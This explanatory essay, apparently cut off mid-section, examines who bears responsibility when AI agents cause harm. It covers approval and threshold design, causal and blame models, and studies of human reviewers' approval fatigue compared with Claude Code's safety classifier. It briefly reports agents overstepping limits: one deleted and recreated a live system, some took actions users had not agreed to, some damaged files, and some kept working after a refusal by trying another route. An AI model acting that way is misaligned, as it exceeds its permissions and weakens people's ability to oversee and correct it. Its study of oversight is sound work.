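# Human responsibility for decisions made with AI: approvals, thresholds, rules and overrides

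## The people around an automated safeguard

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works through a task in steps and makes its own choices at each step, such as which file to open, which software to use or whom to email. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process invoices. Because agents take actions, their mistakes can cost money or destroy data, so the organisations that run them put safeguards in place. A safeguard is any check, by a machine or a person, meant to stop or flag a harmful action by a system. Examples include spending limits, filters on dangerous commands, alarms and requests for permission.

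Every automated safeguard depends on people's decisions. Somebody decides what the agent may access or change, somebody sets the amount above which it must stop and ask, and somebody clicks "approve". Those decisions can lead to harm even when the safeguards work as designed, which raises the question of which of these people are still responsible for it.

An accounting firm might run an agent to pay its bills and clear old files from its storage. The company that built the agent is the developer. The accounting firm is the operator, the organisation that runs the system and controls its settings. An organisation that builds an agent for its own use is both developer and operator. EU law calls the developer the "provider" and the operator the "deployer". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on the roles people play around AI systems, describes the deployer as whoever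 uses the system under its own authority. The accounts clerk who approves, monitors or corrects the agent's work case by case is the front-line reviewer. A regulator is a public body, usually far removed from individual cases, that writes, applies or enforces rules for the system.

These roles overlap in practice. With many agents, the person who wants the job done also has to check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as one reason good oversight is hard.

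### From the rule to the outcome

The chain of responsibility starts long before any invoice arrives, when someone at the firm writes down what the agent is for. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies that use agents, assigns this job to board members, executives and department heads. They set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the route for escalating problems. At that point they can see only types of case, not individual invoices.

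Before handing its internal IT requests to an agent, Dayos, a software company in IMDA's collection of case studies, scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, now go through without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's sign-off, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Whoever did the scoring decided, for thousands of later requests, whether an engineer would check them before anything was done.

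The developer also writes rules by setting defaults. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a change in the company's coding agent. On several subscription plans, an automated check now reviews actions that users used to approve one by one. An administrator can set a different default for a whole organisation. Individual users can add rules that approve certain commands automatically, but auto mode ignores the broadest of these, which would let almost any code run. Three parties have therefore written the rules for a single session, and the user may know only their own.

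A threshold is the score or standard above which a system or organisation acts on a warning. For a bill, it is an amount. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an expenses agent told to flag anything over a hundred dollars. The manager who sets that amount can check last year's bills and how many requests a clerk can process in a day, but she cannot know that a fraudulent invoice for ninety-five dollars will arrive in March. IMDA describes a payroll system from the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 in which the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer before each monthly run, equal to base salaries plus a margin. A larger margin makes it less likely that people's wages are held up, but it lets more errors through.

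No person decides anything at the moment an automated check runs. The outcome depends on the safeguards people built earlier, and some are much stronger than others. A manager can tell the agent in its written instructions never to delete client records, or an engineer can withhold the permission to delete them. IMDA prefers the engineer's method wherever possible, because an agent may bypass or lose track of an instruction. In the Terminal 3 system, secure hardware compares every action with the director's limits and blocks any action outside them. Claude Code's auto mode relies on a classifier, a model that assesses the risk of each action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Anthropic acknowledges that a classifier does not remove the risk, and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

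Some requests reach the clerk for approval. An approval is a person's permission, given before the system carries out an action it has proposed, and the clerk gives it based on what the screen shows. IMDA advises operators to keep these requests short and to make the risk plain. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, puts a plain-language explanation next to complicated commands, for example that a backup will not change the original database. This helps reviewers who cannot read the command, but they are then judging the action by the system's own description of it. The clerk can say yes or no, and some systems also let the reviewer edit the plan, or require a written reason for risky actions. The clerk generally cannot move the threshold or look at the payments that fell below it.

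Human reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Psychologists described it in the 1990s among pilots using automated cockpit aids, and medical researchers later found it among clinicians working with computer advice. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests for permission, is a separate problem that often occurs alongside it. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, names automation bias and requires developers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on developers and does too little about design and working context, which also cause the bias, and the operator controls much of that context.

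After an approval, or instead of one, someone may override the system by going against its recommendation or setting aside a block it has imposed. A clerk does this by refusing to delete a folder that an agent has marked as junk, and a partner does it by forcing through a blocked payment. The partner knows how urgent the payment is but may not know why the block exists. Developers can make overriding harder. For actions that Claude Code's classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which at least makes the override deliberate. IMDA suggests that operators track how often reviewers override an agent by rejecting or changing its proposals, since a very low rate may mean that they are approving proposals without properly reviewing them.

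The last stage is the outcome. Once the money or files are gone, how much anyone can repair depends on whether the action was reversible. Auditors, customers and perhaps a court then read the log already knowing the outcome, which nobody in the chain knew when they acted.

### Approving, monitoring and setting goals

The usual phrase for all this, "human in the loop", is too broad. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to several fields. In aviation, it refers to a person who prevents unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it refers to a person who authorises grave actions, and in machine learning, to a person whose feedback trains the model.

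*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a more useful vocabulary, which separates people by what they do. A human in the loop approves each decision. A human on the loop monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong. A human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. At the accounting firm, these could be a clerk who signs off every payment, a clerk who watches payments go out and can halt them, and a partner who sets the budget and reads the monthly totals. Approving every decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring is quicker but depends on people staying alert, which they struggle to do. The partner can supervise any number of payments but will learn about a wrong one late.

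Baum and Laux offer a clearer way to tell an approver from a monitor: ask what happens if the person does nothing. The action goes ahead if the person is a monitor, but not if they are an approver. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation levels puts the two roles next to each other. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six the human has a limited time to veto the action. These neighbouring levels can lead to very different results. Suppose a forged invoice arrives when the clerk is off sick. It stays in a queue if the rule is "pay once the clerk approves", but it gets paid that day if the rule is "pay at five o'clock unless the clerk objects".

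People who set limits in advance get a place in this scheme too. Baum and Laux's example is a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct in the moment. A person who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand, and revise the setting in the light of how the brake behaves, still exercises control over it. The manager who picked the hundred-dollar threshold is in the same position. She never saw the payment and she shaped what happened to it. (A related term, "human-in-command", which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) takes from EU guidance of 2019, refers to whoever holds ultimate authority over the system.)

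A person can move from one role to another without anyone deciding that they should. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's data on Claude Code users. Newcomers let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at 9% of steps compared with about 5% for newcomers. They relied less on approving actions beforehand and more on stopping the agent while it ran.

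How close a person is to the action is a poor basis for ranking their role. Baum and Laux argue that someone who clicks "approve" without thinking is a necessary part of the process but not an overseer of it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that overseers need the right information, the ability to notice and interpret it, the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that is feasible at the time. They also propose dividing oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a system designer watches for a decline in accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. However, when they tried their template on a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would end up taking responsibility. They worry most about oversight that gives people responsibility without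 the power to prevent harm. This is close to what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

### Three senses of responsibility

"Responsible" means at least three things in these arguments. People are causally responsible for a harm if they made a difference to whether it happened, even if they are not to blame. They are morally responsible if they can fairly be blamed or praised for what happened, which requires some control over it and some knowledge of it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty.

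They often fall on the same person, so people confuse them. But suppose the accounting firm's agent asks to delete a folder called "duplicates", and the clerk's screen shows only the folder's name and size. The clerk approves. The folder held the only copies of a client's tax records, which the firm had promised by contract to keep for six years. Two months earlier, a colleague had warned the office manager that the agent sometimes mistook originals for duplicates. The manager could have switched off the deletions but did nothing.

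The clerk is causally responsible, since a refusal would have saved the files, but it is hard to blame the clerk much given what was on the screen. The manager also affected the outcome and knew enough to deserve blame for it. The firm would ordinarily be liable to the client because it broke its promise, and the client would not need to show that any partner behaved badly. If the screen had instead shown "no other copies found" and the clerk had approved without reading it, much of the blame would shift to the clerk. The manager would still deserve some blame, and the firm's liability would not change.

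Responsibility is hard to assign mostly because control and knowledge both come in degrees. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion piece on AI in government, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) warns that a human can remain formally responsible while relying too heavily on the machine. That may count against the official who stopped checking, and just as much against the managers who set the pace of work.

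The facts of real incidents are rarely so clear. Part of Amazon's cloud business went down in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times blamed a 13-hour outage on Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which had an operator's permissions and no mandatory second reviewer. Amazon rejected that account. It blamed "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured access controls, and said the interruption had affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that the agent had deleted anything.

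Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in what gets blamed, but the two accounts are compatible. An agent can make a destructive choice that is possible only because someone set its permissions too broadly. Amazon later added safeguards, including a mandatory peer review gate for access to live systems. The term "user error" also doesn't identify the user, who could be the engineer who let the agent run, the person who configured the role, or whoever decided that a change to a live system did not need review by a second person.

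## When a human decision counts as a cause of the harm

Whether any one person's decision caused the Amazon outage depends on what counts as a cause. Under the usual definition, the but-for test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea to David Hume and calls it perhaps the most widely used test in injury cases, though courts add rules of their own. The clerk's approval of the deletion of the "duplicates" folder clearly meets the test.

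The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a match in a forest and lightning strikes, and either would have started the fire. The forest would still have burned if either one had been missing, so by the test neither caused the fire. Similarly, suppose two partners each approve a forged invoice at the same moment, and the payment needs only one approval. Each can truthfully say that the money would have gone anyway, so by the test neither caused the loss.

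The but-for test also fails when a second cause would have produced the same harm slightly later. In an example philosophers use, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was perfect and his rock would have shattered it a moment later. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle, but under the but-for test she did not, because it would have broken without her.

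### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles both problems. It starts from a model, which is a list of variables (things that could have gone differently) and a set of equations for how they affect one another. For the forest, let L be 1 if lightning strikes, M be 1 if the arsonist drops the match, and F be 1 if there is a fire. If either lightning or the match is enough to start a fire, F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, F = min(L, M). To find out what would have happened without the arsonist, one sets M to 0 and recalculates F without changing the other equations.

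An event is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions. First, the event and the harm must both have happened. Second, the harm must depend on the event in some set of circumstances, which may differ from the real ones. Third, the description of the event must contain nothing unnecessary, which rules out "dropping a match and sneezing" as the cause of a fire. The dropped match is a cause because the fire would have depended on it if there had been no lightning, and the lightning is a cause because the fire would have depended on it if no one had dropped the match. By the same reasoning, each partner's approval of the forged invoice counts as a cause.

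It is difficult to decide which circumstances we may imagine. If anything were allowed, Billy's throw would also count as a cause of the bottle breaking, since we could imagine that Suzy never threw. Halpern and Pearl therefore require that, in the imagined circumstances, the event still produces the harm even if we reset any of the steps in between to what actually happened. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we keep that fact and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

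Whether an action counts as a cause depends on which variables the causal model includes. If a model has only three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters), it treats both children's throws as causes. Distinguishing them requires adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, if a payment log lists two approvals without showing which one released the money, an investigator cannot tell which approval caused the payment and which was an unused backup.

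The choice of model also determines what can count as a cause. Most people investigating a forest fire take the oxygen in the air for granted, and if the model treats it as background, it cannot be a cause. Similarly, if the people reviewing an outage involving an AI agent take the agent's permissions as given, they will attribute the outage to the agent or the person at the keyboard, and never to the person who set the permissions. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage, because it moves the argument to whether the model represents the world well.

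The definition of a cause is also unsettled. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) compares three versions. Under the newest, which is stricter, the match and the lightning together are the cause of the fire, and each is only part of a cause. The paper does not prove that any version is right, and argues that the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

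### Three reviewers and one bad approval

Being a cause is all or nothing, so it doesn't distinguish degrees of responsibility when many people contribute. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that person did. Anyone who is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins a vote by 6–5, each of the six supporters scores 1, because any of them could have reversed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each supporter scores 1/6.

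Suppose the accounting firm requires three people to review any large deletion, and all three approve one that destroys a client's records. If each had a veto, any one refusal would have saved the records. No other change is needed, so k is 0 and each reviewer scores 1. The scores add up to three because they are not shares of a fixed total. Adding reviewers with vetoes does not reduce anyone's causal responsibility, so ten such reviewers would each score 1 as well.

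The result is different if the majority decides. If all three reviewers approve and one switches to refusing, a majority of two remains, so one colleague would also have to refuse before that reviewer's decision could change the outcome. This makes k equal to 1, and each reviewer scores 1/2. If the vote had been 2–1 for approval, the two who approved would each score 1 and the one who refused would score 0.

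The person who chose majority voting is also a cause of the deletion. If one reviewer had refused, the deletion would still have gone ahead under majority voting, but a veto rule would have stopped it, so the person who chose the rule also scores 1/2. They may have chosen it a year earlier and never seen the folder.

Suppose a single clerk approves a deletion. Had the clerk refused, the agent would have removed the same folder with a routine clean-up script that needs no approval. By the but-for test the clerk did not cause the loss, because the files would have been deleted anyway. But the clerk still scores above zero under Chockler and Halpern's treatment of the bottle, because the script never ran, which makes it like Billy's rock. The clerk scores 1 if we may hold that fact fixed and imagine a refusal after which the agent does nothing more. If we object that this agent would not have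 stopped there, we must also imagine that someone had blocked the script, and this extra change lowers the score to 1/2.

If the clerk had refused and the agent had then used the script, the clerk would score 0. The person who left the script available would score 1, because the files would have survived without the script.

These numbers are cruder than they look, because every change counts equally, however far-fetched it is. Still, according to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that the measure predicted how people assigned responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual test did.

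### Blame depends on what the person knew

A degree of responsibility depends on the actual facts, including those that nobody knew at the time. To allow for ignorance, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame. This is the average of a person's degrees of responsibility in all the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by the probability they gave each situation. In Chockler and Halpern's example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

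A badly informed approver is in a similar position to the marksman with the bullet. Suppose the clerk thinks there is a one in fifty chance that the "duplicates" folder holds the only copies of anything important. The clerk's degree of responsibility is 1, because a refusal would have saved the files, but the clerk's degree of blame is 1/50. The office manager, who could have switched off the deletions, also has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the colleague's warning gave the manager reason to think there was an even chance of losing originals, the manager's degree of blame is 1/2. The calculation also includes whoever designed the screen, if a line reading "no other copies found" would have led the clerk to refuse.

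Judging blame by what a person believed may reward people for not finding out. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor didn't know of the danger, the degree of blame is 0. But the medical literature documents the side effect well, and a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. By that standard, the degree of blame is high. Chockler and Halpern leave open which standard to use, and note that different legal theories have used both, as well as a third based on what the person believed after the event. The clerk's degree of blame depends on whether opening the folder was a realistic option, given the time and access the firm allowed.

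The formula can assign each of the three reviewers with vetoes less blame than it would assign a lone reviewer. Suppose each thinks there is a 20% chance that the deletion is harmful, and a 75% chance that at least one of the other two would catch it if so. Each then sees a 5% chance of contributing to a loss (0.2 × 0.25), so each has a degree of blame of 0.05. A lone reviewer with the same doubts would have a degree of blame of 0.2. Adding reviewers therefore gives each of them a reason to feel safer about approving, even though each one's causal responsibility is still 1. They can't use their reliance on each other as an excuse if they should have known that their colleagues rarely refuse anything.

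Chockler and Halpern think moral judgement must consider a person's intentions and the alternatives open to them. Their definitions leave out both, so they do not offer the definitions as a full theory of moral blame. Their example is President Truman, who was certainly a cause of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done and what would have happened if he had.

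### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with machines that learn, unlike in the cases so far, there may be nobody who knew anything useful. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by explaining in the manual what the machine will do. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles don't normally explode.

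A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed, and the building's operator didn't choose it. The lift learns by trial and error, so it will make some errors even if it was built well. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what they do.

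*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to today's AI agents. Users, developers and operators all lack complete control over what an agent does, which makes it hard to blame any one individual. But we do blame some people who lack complete control, such as drivers who speed on an icy road. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of its dangers. His case is convincing for the lift's particular mistake on a particular day, but much weaker for the decisions to sell the lift, to install it and to do without a manual override.

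*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the debate into "fatalists", who think that the gap cannot be closed, and "deflationists", who think that existing institutions can cope with any remaining uncertainty. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply to the fatalists in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour for her. The agent has a good local reason for declining each meeting, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who need supervision. She did not choose this pattern, and no single refusal would have revealed it.

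Baum and colleagues argue that she still owes the students an answer. They distinguish being answerable, which means having to explain and justify what happened, from being blameworthy. She might show that the refusals were right, or admit that they were wrong but show that she could not reasonably have foreseen them. She can be blamed only if she can do neither.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for a harm they had no chance to foresee, because they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. A person may have had no chance to stop an agent's particular refusal, but she had a chance beforehand to guard against refusals of that type by telling the agent what mattered and checking what it did. On this view, she is answerable even if her precautions were faultless.

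Baum and colleagues also reject the idea that giving one person more responsibility leaves less for the others. If the developer's software failed to follow reasonable instructions, the developer and the researcher can both be fully answerable. They expect cases with too many answerable parties to be more common than cases with too few. The same applies to causation, since the three reviewers with vetoes each score 1.

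Under this reply, someone always has to explain the harm, but there may still be a moral gap, meaning harms for which nobody is to blame. That gap was much of what worried Matthias, though whether it is a problem is a separate question. He describes a remote-controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, through no fault of its operator on Earth, and observes that society simply bears the loss in such cases. *The Start Button Problem* (2025), which looks for a basis for human responsibility in the difference between human and AI behaviour, finds no consensus on any solution to the moral gap.

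### Many hands

Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person in charge of one or more agents, and leave aside cases where several people share oversight. Responsibility was hard to assign in those cases long before AI. Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible.

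Thompson rejects two common ways of assigning responsibility, by rank and to the group as a whole. At the accounting firm, the first could mean blaming a senior partner who had never heard of the folder, and the second would treat the clerk and the manager who ignored a warning as equally at fault. He prefers to ask whether each individual contributed to the outcome and did so willingly, and then to examine their excuses. The Halpern–Pearl definition makes one common excuse, that somebody else would have done it anyway, much harder to use.

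Some ways of combining people's judgements make the problem worse. Suppose the firm's software asks three reviewers to confirm that a supplier is genuine, that the amount is right and that someone did the work. It pays if a majority ticks each box. One reviewer doubts the supplier, another doubts the amount, and the third doubts the work. Each box gets two ticks out of three, so the software pays, although all three reviewers would have refused if it had asked them whether to pay. Each reviewer helped to cause the payment, since removing any one of their ticks would have stopped it, but it is hard to blame them for answering honestly.

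*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a theorem by Braham and van Hees about group decisions of this kind. If a procedure never leaves a gap in responsibility and never fragments it by making different people answer for different parts of the outcome, then one person must be deciding everything. An organisation that wants several reviewers therefore has to accept some risk of gaps or fragmentation. In this example, also asking each reviewer for an overall verdict would have caught the mistake.

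### Tracking and tracing

A different approach is to ask what an organisation would have to set up in advance for someone to be properly responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took up this question in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* because governments and campaigners had agreed that autonomous weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had said exactly what that meant. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may have too little information or too few options, or may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions.

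The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would act differently if either were different. An image classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies illustrates how this can fail. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The accounting firm's reason for caution is that it promised to keep its client's records for six years. An agent that identifies duplicates by file name may get most of them right, but it is not responding to that reason.

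The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. Drivers too drunk to control a car are still responsible for a crash, because their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink when they knew they would be driving.

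The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that they are responsible, but overestimate what the weapon can do. No one has both kinds of understanding, so there is a responsibility gap even though many people are involved. The accounting firm would have the same gap if its software engineer knew that the agent confused originals with duplicates but relied on the clerk to notice, while the clerk accepted the job of approving deletions without knowing about the flaw. The original story has no such gap, because the manager knew about the flaw and could hardly have been surprised to be held responsible.

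The conditions create duties before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots who fly with an automatic collision-avoidance system. A pilot should check before take-off, or have others check, that the cockpit will allow the right action in an emergency, and designers must make that check possible. If the pilot did everything reasonable and the system still left no way to avoid a crash, responsibility may trace back to the designers. By the same reasoning, a reviewer should ask before accepting the job whether the screen gives enough information to refuse a bad request, and the operator should be able to answer.

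Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers has meaningful control over it and is to blame for the result.

The tracing condition depends partly on psychology, because people who do not see an outcome as theirs are less likely to try to prevent it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how far this sense of ownership depends on having a choice. They recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone in trouble, such as bad weather, and had up to seven seconds each time to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI system greyed out those it judged unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available depending on the participant's group. Participants could also reject all the actions. In the last round every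 action led to a crash, and participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

Participants with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else and felt that they had done less to cause the crash. Those with two, four and six options did not differ significantly, so participants felt less responsible only when they had no real choice. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly either, so the single-option group did not shift responsibility to the developer. Ratings of the AI system did differ between the groups with one and six options, although the paper's abstract reports no change.

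The group with one option also made the best decisions in the first nine rounds, because the AI's remaining suggestion was always correct. Faas and colleagues see a trade-off between safety and a sense of responsibility. The participants were novices in a simulation with nothing at stake. Those with more options had also crashed more often in the earlier rounds, which may have influenced how responsible they felt at the end.

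The final round also shows that people can feel responsible for a harm without being a cause of it. None of the available actions could have saved the drone, so having six gave participants no more control over the crash than having one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by giving overseers pseudo-choices that keep them feeling responsible for outcomes they cannot change.

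## Approving what a machine proposes

A clerk who reviews an agent's requests can approve or refuse each one, but after a few weeks even a diligent clerk may approve them all. Suppose the accounting firm's agent sends 200 requests a day and one in a thousand would do harm. The clerk then sees about one harmful request per working week, among some 999 harmless ones. Reading a request takes half a minute and almost never changes the answer, so the clerk starts to skim and soon recognises requests by their general look. Skimming seems harmless, since even a clerk who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time. The harmful request looks like the rest, so the clerk approves it too.

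For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about working with coding agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee's account shows how approval fatigue sets in. This person worried about permission requests at first, but found them all much alike and "stopped caring."

Users may approve nearly every request and still be reading them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in the year, put the figure at 93%. Most of these requests concern routine commands, so a user who read every word might approve nearly as many. The 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude presents for approval is more telling, because it suggests that users are willing to say no when they stop to think about what the agent intends. But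 people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so finding out whether they would notice a dangerous request requires sending them one.

### The planted command

Anthropic studied whether 1,053 paid professional testers would approve clearly dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in an environment built for the purpose, where nothing dangerous could run even if a tester approved it. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

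The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue explains only part of this failure. Even early on, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. They may have brought habits from their everyday work, cared little about a project that wasn't theirs, or failed to understand the command. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures in the fall from 17% to 5% come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

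An operator might use both checks, hoping that the person will catch what the classifier misses. Testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that testers approved.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together the two checks stop 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. At their usual rate, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They stopped 6, so they seem to have done worse than usual on those commands. The gain could be even smaller in practice, because people may read a request less carefully if they know a machine has already screened it.

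The task was artificial, and the testers had nothing to lose by clicking yes. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The planted commands were blatant, so a classifier ought to do well on them, but it does less well on subtler cases. Anthropic had earlier tried the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the employee had agreed to. An attentive employee would have known that they had not agreed. Anthropic accepts that for people who already review every action carefully, switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards. The tester study therefore suggests that the classifier does better than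 hurried reviewers, but it doesn't show how the classifier compares with careful ones.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

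### Reviewing for months, and to a deadline

Reviewers can also become more likely to approve a machine's work over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and they left 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

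The reviewers may have been right to relax, since the agents' code may have improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and had no measure of code quality. But approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date, which counts against better code as the main explanation. They also see the drop in comments as a sign of habit, arguing that reviewers with well-founded trust would keep inspecting as closely as before. That argument is weaker, since good code gives a reviewer less to comment on.

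In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, and the true share may be lower. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of the 16 participants said they did.

Deadlines make people less likely to check an agent's work. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described having three hours to deliver a piece of work: "I'm not going to read anything." Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent to go faster. A manager who sets a tight deadline is therefore also deciding, perhaps unknowingly, how much people will check the agent's work.

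People do take more care when the stakes seem higher, but this doesn't help when a dangerous request looks routine. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect.

### What the reviewer can see

Practitioners mostly understand the parts of an agent's work that they can observe, such as changed files, logs and displayed reasoning. In the survey, 73% believed that they fully understood what their agents did. Almost half of the interviewees, however, described their understanding as partial or absent. One had approved an action and then watched the agent do something different from what they expected.

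The typical permission request gives the approver little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, most requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. The products save fuller displays for file edits and whole plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage agents had done to users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched the requests off, a workaround discussed later. In 31 the request was uninformative. One example is "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The clerk who saw only the name and size of the "duplicates" folder also had too little information to judge the request.

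Showing people every step an agent takes does not ensure that they catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when the display listed every step along with running summaries. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% said that they sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's displayed reasoning because they are short of time, tired or faced with too much of it.

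A refusal can be unclear too. One interviewee turned down several of an agent's requests, then noticed that it had stopped asking and carried on working. Agents often try another approach after a refusal. This may be harmless, but the interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

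### When people ask to be asked

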